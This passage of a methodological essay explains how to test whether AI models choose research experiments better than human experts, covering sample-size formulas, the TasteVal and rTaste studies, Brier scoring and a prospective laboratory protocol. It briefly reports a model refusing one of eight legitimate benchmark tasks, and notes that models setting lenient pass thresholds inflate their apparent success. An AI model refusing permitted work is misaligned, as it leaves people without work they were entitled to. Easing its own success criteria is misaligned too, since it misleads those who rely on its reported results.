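The system's lead is significant at the 5% level only if the experts beat it on no more than one pair. The system would then have been right on at least 21 of the 22 pairs that the experts got right but on at most 8 of the other 23, which is hard to believe when it was right on less than two-thirds of the pairs overall. If its answers were unrelated to the experts', it would beat them on about 15 pairs and lose to them on about 8. A split at least that uneven would occur 21% of the time even if the two were equally accurate.

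The 45 pairs therefore give only weak evidence that the system beats the majority vote, and almost none that it beats the best expert on each topic, because the system's and the best expert's scores differ by only two pairs. The system's 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence, and clearly shows that it can pick winners. The margin of error there is about 2 points, or 3 if each paper supplied five pairs with somewhat related results. But 45 pairs are too few to measure how well people pick winners. To be reasonably sure of detecting a gap as large as the one between the system and the majority vote, Wen and colleagues would have needed about 160 pairs, assuming the two sets of answers were unrelated.

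Any study that reports two scores on the same questions should also publish the number of questions that only one side got right. This number fits on one line, and nobody else can run this test without it.

### How many decisions a test needs

The number of comparisons needed to tell a win rate from 50% depends on the true rate, *p*. For an 80% chance of getting a result that passes the 5% threshold (known as 80% power), the tester needs about this many independent comparisons:

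*n* = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Baig and colleagues' test, TASTE, has 92 pairs of proposals, enough to reliably detect a true win rate of about 64% or more. Anthropic's 129 detours are enough to detect one of 62% or more. With 45 comparisons, a model whose true win rate is 60% has only about a one-in-four chance of passing the threshold.

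If the model and the experts answer the same questions, the number of questions needed depends on how often only one side is right. Questions that both sides get right or both get wrong don't help show which is more accurate. If the model's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher, the tester needs about 155 questions when only one side is right on 20% of them, and about 310 when only one side is right on 40%.

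The tester needs to decide how to count ties before the test starts. Suppose a judge compares the model's choice with the expert's in 200 cases, prefers the model's in 60 and the expert's in 40, and calls the other 100 equal. The model's win rate is 60% if the tester drops the ties, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 30% if they count as losses. The first two figures describe the same evidence, a 20-case lead for the model. Forcing the judge to choose is worse, because it turns the ties into something like coin tosses. The expected score would then be 110 to 90, and a gap at least that large arises by chance 18% of the time, compared with 6% for 60 to 40. The simplest solution is to report all three counts.

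Decisions from one project also tend to go the same way. If the model suspects the fungus early, it will probably do well on the next ten decisions about the seedlings, but those are closer to one success than to ten. When each project supplies *m* decisions, and the results within a project have a correlation of *r*, the tester needs more decisions by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With ten decisions per project and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. A test of 200 decisions from 20 projects is then only as precise as a test of about 71 independent decisions, and detecting a 60% win rate takes about 540 decisions instead of 194. Taking three decisions from each of 91 projects would cut that total by about half.

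The tester can calculate the margin of error with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing whole projects at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the win rate each time. Drawing single decisions instead would treat decisions from the same project as independent and make the margin too narrow.

### Giving experts days instead of minutes

Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe built TasteVal, published in October 2026, to test experts and models on a series of experiments. Its eight tasks are new and secret, and cover work such as choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making a model resist harmful requests. They published one example task because they had not used it. The task is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages.

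The person or model under test describes experiments in words and never writes code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments and reports the results without knowing whether a human or a model proposed them. Each attempt may use 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and last up to 120 hours. Using a separate coding agent keeps coding skill out of the comparison. It didn't seem to hurt the models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it both proposed and ran the experiments.

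The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They then worked for a median of 67 hours, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

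The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, achieved 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like reaching the expert's final result in about 17 hours instead of 40.

The difference in final results was much smaller. On a scale where a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. The two figures can both be right because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model only slightly better throughout may reach 1.00 after 20 hours, which doubles its multiplier. The multiplier is more useful to a laboratory short of computing time, and the final score is more useful to one that wants the best possible result.

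The baseline was demanding in one respect, because it compared the best attempt from about three experts per task with the average of the model's six attempts. An equally skilled model would beat the best of three people only a quarter of the time, so the multiplier may understate Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert.

In other ways, the experts may have been at a disadvantage. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 of their requests per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the experts had left out details the coding agent needed. Rejections per proposed experiment fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, so the experts were still learning how to brief the agent. Sherburn notes that rejected requests used no computing time, but early requests that were accepted may also have been worse than later ones. It may also be easier for a Claude model than for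 a person to write instructions for another Claude model, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also did well, with a multiplier of 1.60.

Effort and money also affect who wins. Claude Opus 5.0 lost to the experts at its low reasoning setting, with a multiplier of 0.58, but scored 1.29 at its highest setting. An average attempt, including computing, cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 32 times and keep the best result.

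### How far the TasteVal interval can be trusted

The 48 attempts cover only eight tasks, with six attempts at each. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks, because the multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude. Sherburn's bootstrap accounts for this by resampling tasks first and then attempts within them, but it does not resample the experts. If an expert happens to do badly on one task, the results vary more between tasks and the interval widens, but a disadvantage that the experts had on every task would not show up in the interval.

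Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, so its result is based on seven. Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data and found almost the same multiplier, 2.25, after scoring every model and the experts on only those seven tasks. Treating the refusal as missing data is right for measuring judgment, but a laboratory that needed the eighth task done would have got no answer from the model.

With so few tasks, a bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A rough correction, which assumes the tasks' multipliers are log-normally distributed, widens the interval to about 1.0 to 5.3. The evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the experts is therefore borderline.

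Its score also depends on a conversion. Sherburn compared the newest models with Opus 5.0, then converted the results into expert units using models that could be measured against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion rate between two such reference points varied up to ninefold from task to task.

The trend over time is more reliable than any single multiplier because every model was tested on the same tasks against the same baseline. Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores, however, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

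### Whether TasteVal measures taste

Hall and Myers summarise the TasteVal result as a claim about AI's "ability to self-direct research", and object that AI development is a much cleaner field than the social sciences. Their summary is broader than what TasteVal tests, because Sherburn defines taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and TasteVal covers only the last two. In Ines's terms, it tests whether a model would culture the roots or measure the salt, but not whether it would choose to study the seedlings.

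The tasks are also designed so that each has a score that takes minutes to compute and closely predicts the final result. To find out how much this helps, Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts working under the same conditions. Still, the drop suggests that a good part of the models' success depends on having a clear score to improve.

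ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of taste that a clear score can hide. One is knowing whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is knowing whether the score reflects anything valuable, which is much harder to check and so harder to train. TasteVal requires neither, because each task fixes both the scale and the score.

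The distinction changes forecasts considerably. In ronbodkin's model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 if judgment about value improves slowly, and in June 2027 if it improves as fast as judgment about scale. When Sherburn put the TasteVal trend into another forecasting model, the chance that better taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out improve as fast as the part it measures. ronbodkin assumes they improve more slowly, and there is little evidence for either assumption.

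The models seem to have only tuned and combined known methods, but so did the experts. Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. Of the experts' final submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. The lack of invention therefore doesn't count against the models in a comparison with these experts, but it does mean that TasteVal provides little evidence about who would have more original ideas.

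Sherburn also found that people were better at one part of experimental judgment, which was accounting for noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet its multiplier was 1.72. Models can evidently make up for weak judgment about noise on tasks where the score is fairly stable. In Ines's greenhouse, where survival varies a lot from tray to tray, rarely repeating experiments could lead her to pursue a treatment that does nothing.

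### Picking the best of many models

A tester who tries many models and reports the best one is more likely to report a score that is high by luck. If 20 models all guess independently, the best of them will score 64% on average on 45 pairs and 60% on 92 pairs. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will appear significantly better than guessing by the usual threshold.

The same happens when a tester tries several prompts, reasoning settings or scoring rules. Wen and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts for the models without extra training, and compared versions of their own system on test pairs. This choice hardly affects their result, because the version they chose scored 77% and the alternatives about 48%. That gap is far larger than luck could produce on so many pairs.

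One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each model. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of models, so with 20 models each must pass a threshold of 0.25%. Detecting a true win rate of 60% then takes about 370 comparisons instead of 194. The correction is stricter than necessary when models make similar mistakes, because their chances of passing by luck overlap. A tester can also use half the decisions to choose the best model and the other half to measure it, which works no matter how many models and prompts were tried on the first half.

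On TasteVal, four models had multipliers above 1 at their highest settings in the standard set-up, but only Opus 5.5's interval excluded 1, and its result would not pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20 models. That correction is probably too strict here, since anyone would have expected one of the newest models to come first. The other three models don't provide separate confirmation, because all four were compared with the same experts. If the experts who attempted one task happened to do badly, all four models would look better. Testing Opus 5.5 on new tasks with new experts would tell us more than testing a twenty-first model on the old ones.

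## Running a test on decisions whose outcomes are still unknown

In a prospective test, the model and the experts record their choices before anyone runs the experiments. Because nobody knows the outcomes yet, the model cannot have read them, the person who writes up the options cannot hint at them, and the tester cannot pick out cases where the expert went wrong. However, a prospective test requires paying for the experiments and waiting for the results.

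### The protocol

Suppose 25 greenhouse laboratories like Ines's agree to compare their own judgment with a model's for 40 weeks. The test could run as follows.

1. The tester fixes the set of decisions. Every Monday, each laboratory will write down the problem it is working on and two experiments it could run next, without indicating which it prefers. That gives 1,000 decisions.
2. Before the first Monday, an outsider draws a random sample of laboratories and weeks.
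3. The tester publishes a plan that nobody can edit afterwards. It sets out how and when judges will decide which of two experiments was more useful, how ties and failed runs will count, and which comparison is the main one.
4. On each sampled Monday, the expert and the model read the same notes. Without seeing each other's answers, each records a choice and the probability that the judges will find it the better one.
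5. Where the two disagree, technicians who do not know who chose which experiment run both.
6. Judges, who do not know either, compare the two results.
7. The tester publishes every sampled decision, including ties, failed runs and decisions that nobody could test.

Testers have to write the plan before the experts and the model make their choices, because a probability is meaningless until the event it refers to is defined. The plan should also specify the exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting and tools. A tester who can change these after seeing results can keep whichever combination did best.

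Researchers who register their experiments can easily forget to register how they will compare the forecasts. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) told forecasters that each replication would follow a public, timestamped plan. They had no such plan for their analysis of the forecasts, so they advise readers to treat their results cautiously.

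The judges in step 6 know how both experiments turned out. This knowledge does less harm than in a retrospective test, because both experiments were actually run and bad luck can affect either one.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast *p* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

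Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*p* − *Y*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a colleague and a model each forecast four results in Ines's greenhouse.

| Event | Happened? | Colleague | Squared error | Model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root culture finds a fungus | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Irrigation water is too salty | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.90 |
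| Steamed soil raises survival | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Shade cloth raises survival | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.11 | | 0.35 |

If each had answered only yes or no, they would have given the same answers and got three out of four right. But their probabilities score differently, and the model's probabilities score worse than answering 50% every time, mostly because it gave the wrong answer about the salt a probability close to 100%.

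Ines also needs the probabilities to decide whether a fix is worth its cost. Suppose a water filter costs $200 and would save $1,000 worth of seedlings if salt is the cause. The filter is worth buying if the chance of salt is above 20%. If an adviser tells her only that fungus is the more likely cause, she can't tell whether to buy the filter, because the chance of salt could still be above or below 20%.

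Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for answering 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The score has three components, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. Calibration is how closely the forecasts match the observed rates, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the task, calculated as the overall rate of the event multiplied by one minus that rate. If only one experiment in ten succeeds, a forecaster who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual experiments. A tester should therefore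 always report what a constant forecast would have scored.

### rTaste

The closest existing test is *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of AI research agents. Kanke let the models choose their own questions, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and experts a fixed problem in TasteVal. Kanke then tried to run every experiment the models proposed.

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, all first posted between 3 August and 24 September 2026 so that little follow-up work existed. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments that could show whether a direction deserved more investment. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of copies, where two drafted experiments, one criticised them and one chose the final five.

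Each proposal named a statistic and a threshold that the statistic had to pass. After the proposals were fixed, the model gave the probability that each would pass and ranked the five by how much each was worth pursuing. Kanke ran no experiments for a paper until all twelve agents and teams had committed. A provider refused one set of requests, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

A separate coding model then implemented each experiment without seeing the forecasts, the ranking or the proposer's name. It had one A100 chip for at most 45 minutes per experiment, regardless of the experiment's rank. Kanke deleted the results the model reported and reran its code on a fresh machine, and 412 of the 415 experiments produced a number. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two other AI judges searched the literature for close earlier work. By these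 judgments, 194 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of.

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from giving every experiment the pass rate of the other six papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well. The agents scored 0.006 better than the fresh copy, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave 0.179. The agents' searching and reading therefore gave them no measurable advantage. Kanke notes that the design may partly explain this, because each proposal had to be complete enough for another model to carry out.

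Comparing the six models by Brier score alone would be misleading because their experiments passed at very different rates. The last column of the table shows the Brier score a forecaster would have received by predicting each model's actual pass rate for all of its experiments.

| Model | Experiments that passed | Brier score | Score for always giving the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
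| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

GPT-6 Astra's score is far better than Claude Opus 5.5's, but most of the difference is because Astra forecast events that seldom happen, which is easier. Compared with the constant forecast in the last column, Astra's error was about a quarter lower and Opus 5.5's about a fifth lower. GPT-6 Luna did worse than the constant forecast.

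The pass rates mostly reflect how strict a test each model set for itself. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the cautious end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, while the other models usually required only the central estimate to clear it. For one paper, four agents or teams tested the same idea and all four results supported it, but only the three that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. AI reviewers also found that half of the sound experiments that failed still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Counting passes as successes would reward models for setting easy tests, so in a comparison with experts somebody else should set the threshold for both sides.

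The rankings come closest to measuring research judgment. In 38% of the sets, the experiment the agent ranked first was the one the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment the agent had written down first (95% interval −8 to 15). The agent's top-ranked experiments also weren't sound, valuable and new more often than random picks.

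The rankings may still be useful. In 47% of sets, the agents gave the top rank to the experiment they had written first, so both rules picked the same one. The rules differed in only about 44 sets, and a 3-point lead amounts to two or three of them. The test could easily have missed a real advantage of 10 points.

On the other hand, even the 38% may overstate the agents' skill. The auditors ranked the experiments after seeing the results and tended to give higher ranks to those that had passed. The agents favoured experiments that were likely to pass, and 47% of their first choices passed, compared with 29% of their last choices. Both groups also preferred obvious follow-ups, so some of their agreement may come from shared tastes.

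### What rTaste leaves open

Kanke's study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the models choose better or worse than researchers. AI models also supplied every label, and two of the three auditors were among the six models under test. Kanke checked the auditors once, by having another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments. A majority of the auditors caught the defect in eight of the copies and flagged none of the originals.

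The auditors agreed moderately well about value, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less about whether an experiment had followed its plan, with a kappa between 0.09 and 0.32. One judge of novelty found close earlier work for 28 of the 415 experiments and the other found it for 117, so the number of experiments counted as new depends on the judge.

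Auditors also judged experiments unsound more often when Claude Opus 5.5 implemented them (18%) than when GPT-6.1 Sol did (3%). Each agent or team worked on each paper only once, so nobody knows how much its choices would change on a second attempt. The agents also knew that all five of their experiments would run, and they might have thought harder about their rankings if those had decided which experiments ran.

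Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own experiments. An easier first step would be to have language-processing researchers rank the existing 83 sets, which would take each person about 14 hours at ten minutes a set. The test would no longer be prospective, because Kanke has published the outcomes, but researchers who had not seen them could still provide a baseline.

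Experiments this small are unlikely to be too expensive to run. Proposing, coding and rerunning a set of five cost $15 on average for a single agent and $24 for a team. The whole collection cost about $1,600, not counting the auditors and other judges.

### How well people predict unpublished results

There is more evidence about people than about AI models, because social scientists have collected forecasts of unpublished experiments for years. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict the results of 15 variations on an experiment about how hard people work at a dull online task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. The academics made smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at ranking the 15 variations, which is the skill needed to choose between experiments.

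The Social Science Prediction Platform now collects such forecasts routinely. According to the platform's newsletter, one economics journal encourages authors to post their studies there after it has accepted their plans and before any outcome data exist. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the results well. Expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy.

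More confident forecasters were less accurate. This may not hold when people rank proposals instead of predicting effects, but a tester who wants to keep only confident judgments as labels, as in TASTE, should first check whether more confident judgments turn out to be right more often.

Replications, which repeat a published experiment with new participants, give forecasters a clear yes-or-no question. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the final price serves as the group's probability. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings. Market prices were right for 73% of them, and the average answers to a survey of the same people were right for 66%. The average price implied that 63% would replicate, but only 49% did. Chandrashekar and colleagues excluded anyone with inside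 information about the replications from a later study of 28 findings. Forecasters were again too optimistic, predicting that 70% would replicate when 57% did.

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, tested how well people and automated systems could predict whether published findings would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports people's forecasts for 3,000 papers, but the researchers could check these against only 37 replications. Given one finding that replicated and one that did not, the forecasts gave the first a higher chance of replicating about 76% of the time, with either of two methods of combining people's views. The programme's three automated systems were not consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings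 on Research Credibility* (2026). The programme began in 2019, so the result for those systems is poor evidence about current language models.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round of a public competition for newer automated methods, in which ten teams forecast the unreleased outcomes of 132 replications. No team beat 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%, even though the organisers counted only each team's best set of forecasts. The organisers then released those outcomes for training, and all 15 teams in the second round beat 0.25.

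Only 8 of 15 teams did so in the third round, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The forecasts still ranked the claims usefully, since 61% of those in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the claims that teams were most confident about replicated much less often than predicted, possibly because the teams had learned from earlier rounds, where just over half of the claims replicated, compared with 46% in the third. There were also only 41 new claims, and they came from a different project, on health behaviour. If a laboratory moves a model to a new field, the model's rankings may likewise hold up while its probabilities need correcting.

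Language models have done well at predicting how people will respond in survey experiments. In an early paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the part of participants in 70 experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and reports accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not been posted by the model's training cut-off, so memorised answers do not explain the result. Correlations were lower on a second set of 15 very large studies, but comparable to those of pooled experts.

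GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a correlation does not measure. If three treatments raise survival by 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation of 1. It would pick the best treatment every time, but its predictions might lead Ines to pay for one that is not worth its cost. GPT-4 was also predicting how Americans answer surveys in experiments that already existed, which is very different from judging which experiment is worth running.

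### A full design

In the test with 25 greenhouse laboratories, nobody has to run anything extra when the model and the expert agree. The tester needs 194 disagreements, by the sample-size formula for win rates, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. If the two sides disagree on 40% of decisions, the tester has to sample 194/0.4 = 485 of the 1,000 decisions.

In one of these decisions, Ines's laboratory lists a root culture and a salt test as options. Ines chooses the culture and gives it a 60% chance of proving more useful. The model chooses the salt test and gives it 70%, leaving 30% for the culture. Technicians run both, and the judges find the culture more useful. Ines wins the comparison, with a squared error of 0.16 against the model's 0.49.

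Running both options for 194 disagreements takes 388 experiments. The laboratories would have run one of each pair anyway, so the test adds 194. If the two sides disagreed on only 20% of decisions, the tester would have to collect 970 decisions to find 194 disagreements, but the number of experiments would stay the same. The tester can run a short pilot to estimate the rate of disagreement before choosing a sample size.

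Suppose the model wins 116 of the 194, or 60%. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Over all 485 decisions, the model's choice is better in 24%, worse in 16% and the same in 60%. The tester should publish these figures next to the win rate because they show how much would change if the laboratories followed the model.

The model and the expert can agree on the worse option, and the win rate doesn't measure these shared mistakes. To look for them, the tester can draw 30 of the 291 agreements at random and run the rejected option as well. If the rejected option turns out better in 12 of the 30, the model and the expert were both wrong in roughly 40% of the agreements.

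The figure of 485 assumes that the decisions are independent. With only 25 laboratories, even a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same laboratory would raise it to about 750, so recruiting more laboratories would help more than collecting decisions on more Mondays.

The cost depends almost entirely on the kind of experiment. Running 388 experiments would cost about $1,500 at rTaste's average of about $4 each. It would cost $49,000 at the $127 that Wang and colleagues estimated for a typical language-model experiment, and $1.1 million at the roughly $2,800 per project in the study where researchers carried out ideas for prompting. When running both options is too expensive, the tester can choose one at random, but will then need more disagreements.

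### Slow results and fast-changing models

By the time a year-long test ends, nobody may be using the model it tested. If the best compute multiplier on TasteVal kept doubling every three months, the best model at the end of the year would have a multiplier 16 times that of the tested model.

The tester can let newer models join late by sealing the notes and all the results until the end. Each new model then reads the same notes and records its own choices. But a new model may reject an option that the old model and the expert both chose, and in most of those cases nobody ran the alternative. The tester can use the 30 agreements for which both options were run to represent the rest, counting each as about ten agreements.

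Another way to save time is to use finished but unpublished research, as the replication competition did, so that results are available as soon as the forecasts are in. This gives up some protection, since the people who know the outcomes may leak them or choose which projects to offer. It also leaves out projects that were never finished.

Interim milestones give earlier but less accurate answers. The greenhouse plan might call for judging each pair of treatments after three weeks and again after twelve. Suppose the three-week verdict matches the twelve-week one 80% of the time. A model with a true win rate of 60% would then win only 56% of the early comparisons, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Detecting a 56% win rate takes about 540 disagreements (some 1,350 decisions) instead of 194.

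The plan also has to set how many times the tester will look at the results. A tester who checks at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, will find a difference in about 14% of tests where none exists.

### When the choices affect what gets done

If a laboratory's managers see which project the model chose, they may give that project the best technician and extra time. The project may then succeed because of those resources, just as a grant can help a panel's pick succeed. An expert who sees the model's answer may also copy it, or avoid it out of pride.

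Keeping the choices secret prevents this. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament whose organisers hid professional forecasters' answers from the competing bots so that the bots could not copy them. To prove later that nobody changed the sealed choices, the tester can publish a hash of the file that contains them. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise anyone could discover a choice between two options by computing the hash for each.

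Secrecy may also make people and models less careful, because their choices then have no consequences. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) gave forecasts real consequences and still tested them fairly. They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the prices would determine which experiments the team replicated. The team would replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between.

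Without the random draw, traders would have had no reason to bet on a study they expected to end up in the middle, because it would never produce a result. The draw gave each of those studies a 2-in-17 chance of producing one. To compensate, Holzmeister and colleagues multiplied the payouts for winning bets on those studies by 8.5. A tester who chooses options with an uneven coin applies the same correction.

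Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. That 50-percentage-point gap probably overstates how well the market could rank a typical pair of studies, because it compares the extremes and leaves out most of the middle. A research organisation could use the same rule for its own pilot experiments, running those that the model and the experts rate highest and lowest, plus a few drawn at random from the rest. It would have to spend part of its budget on experiments that everyone expects to fail.
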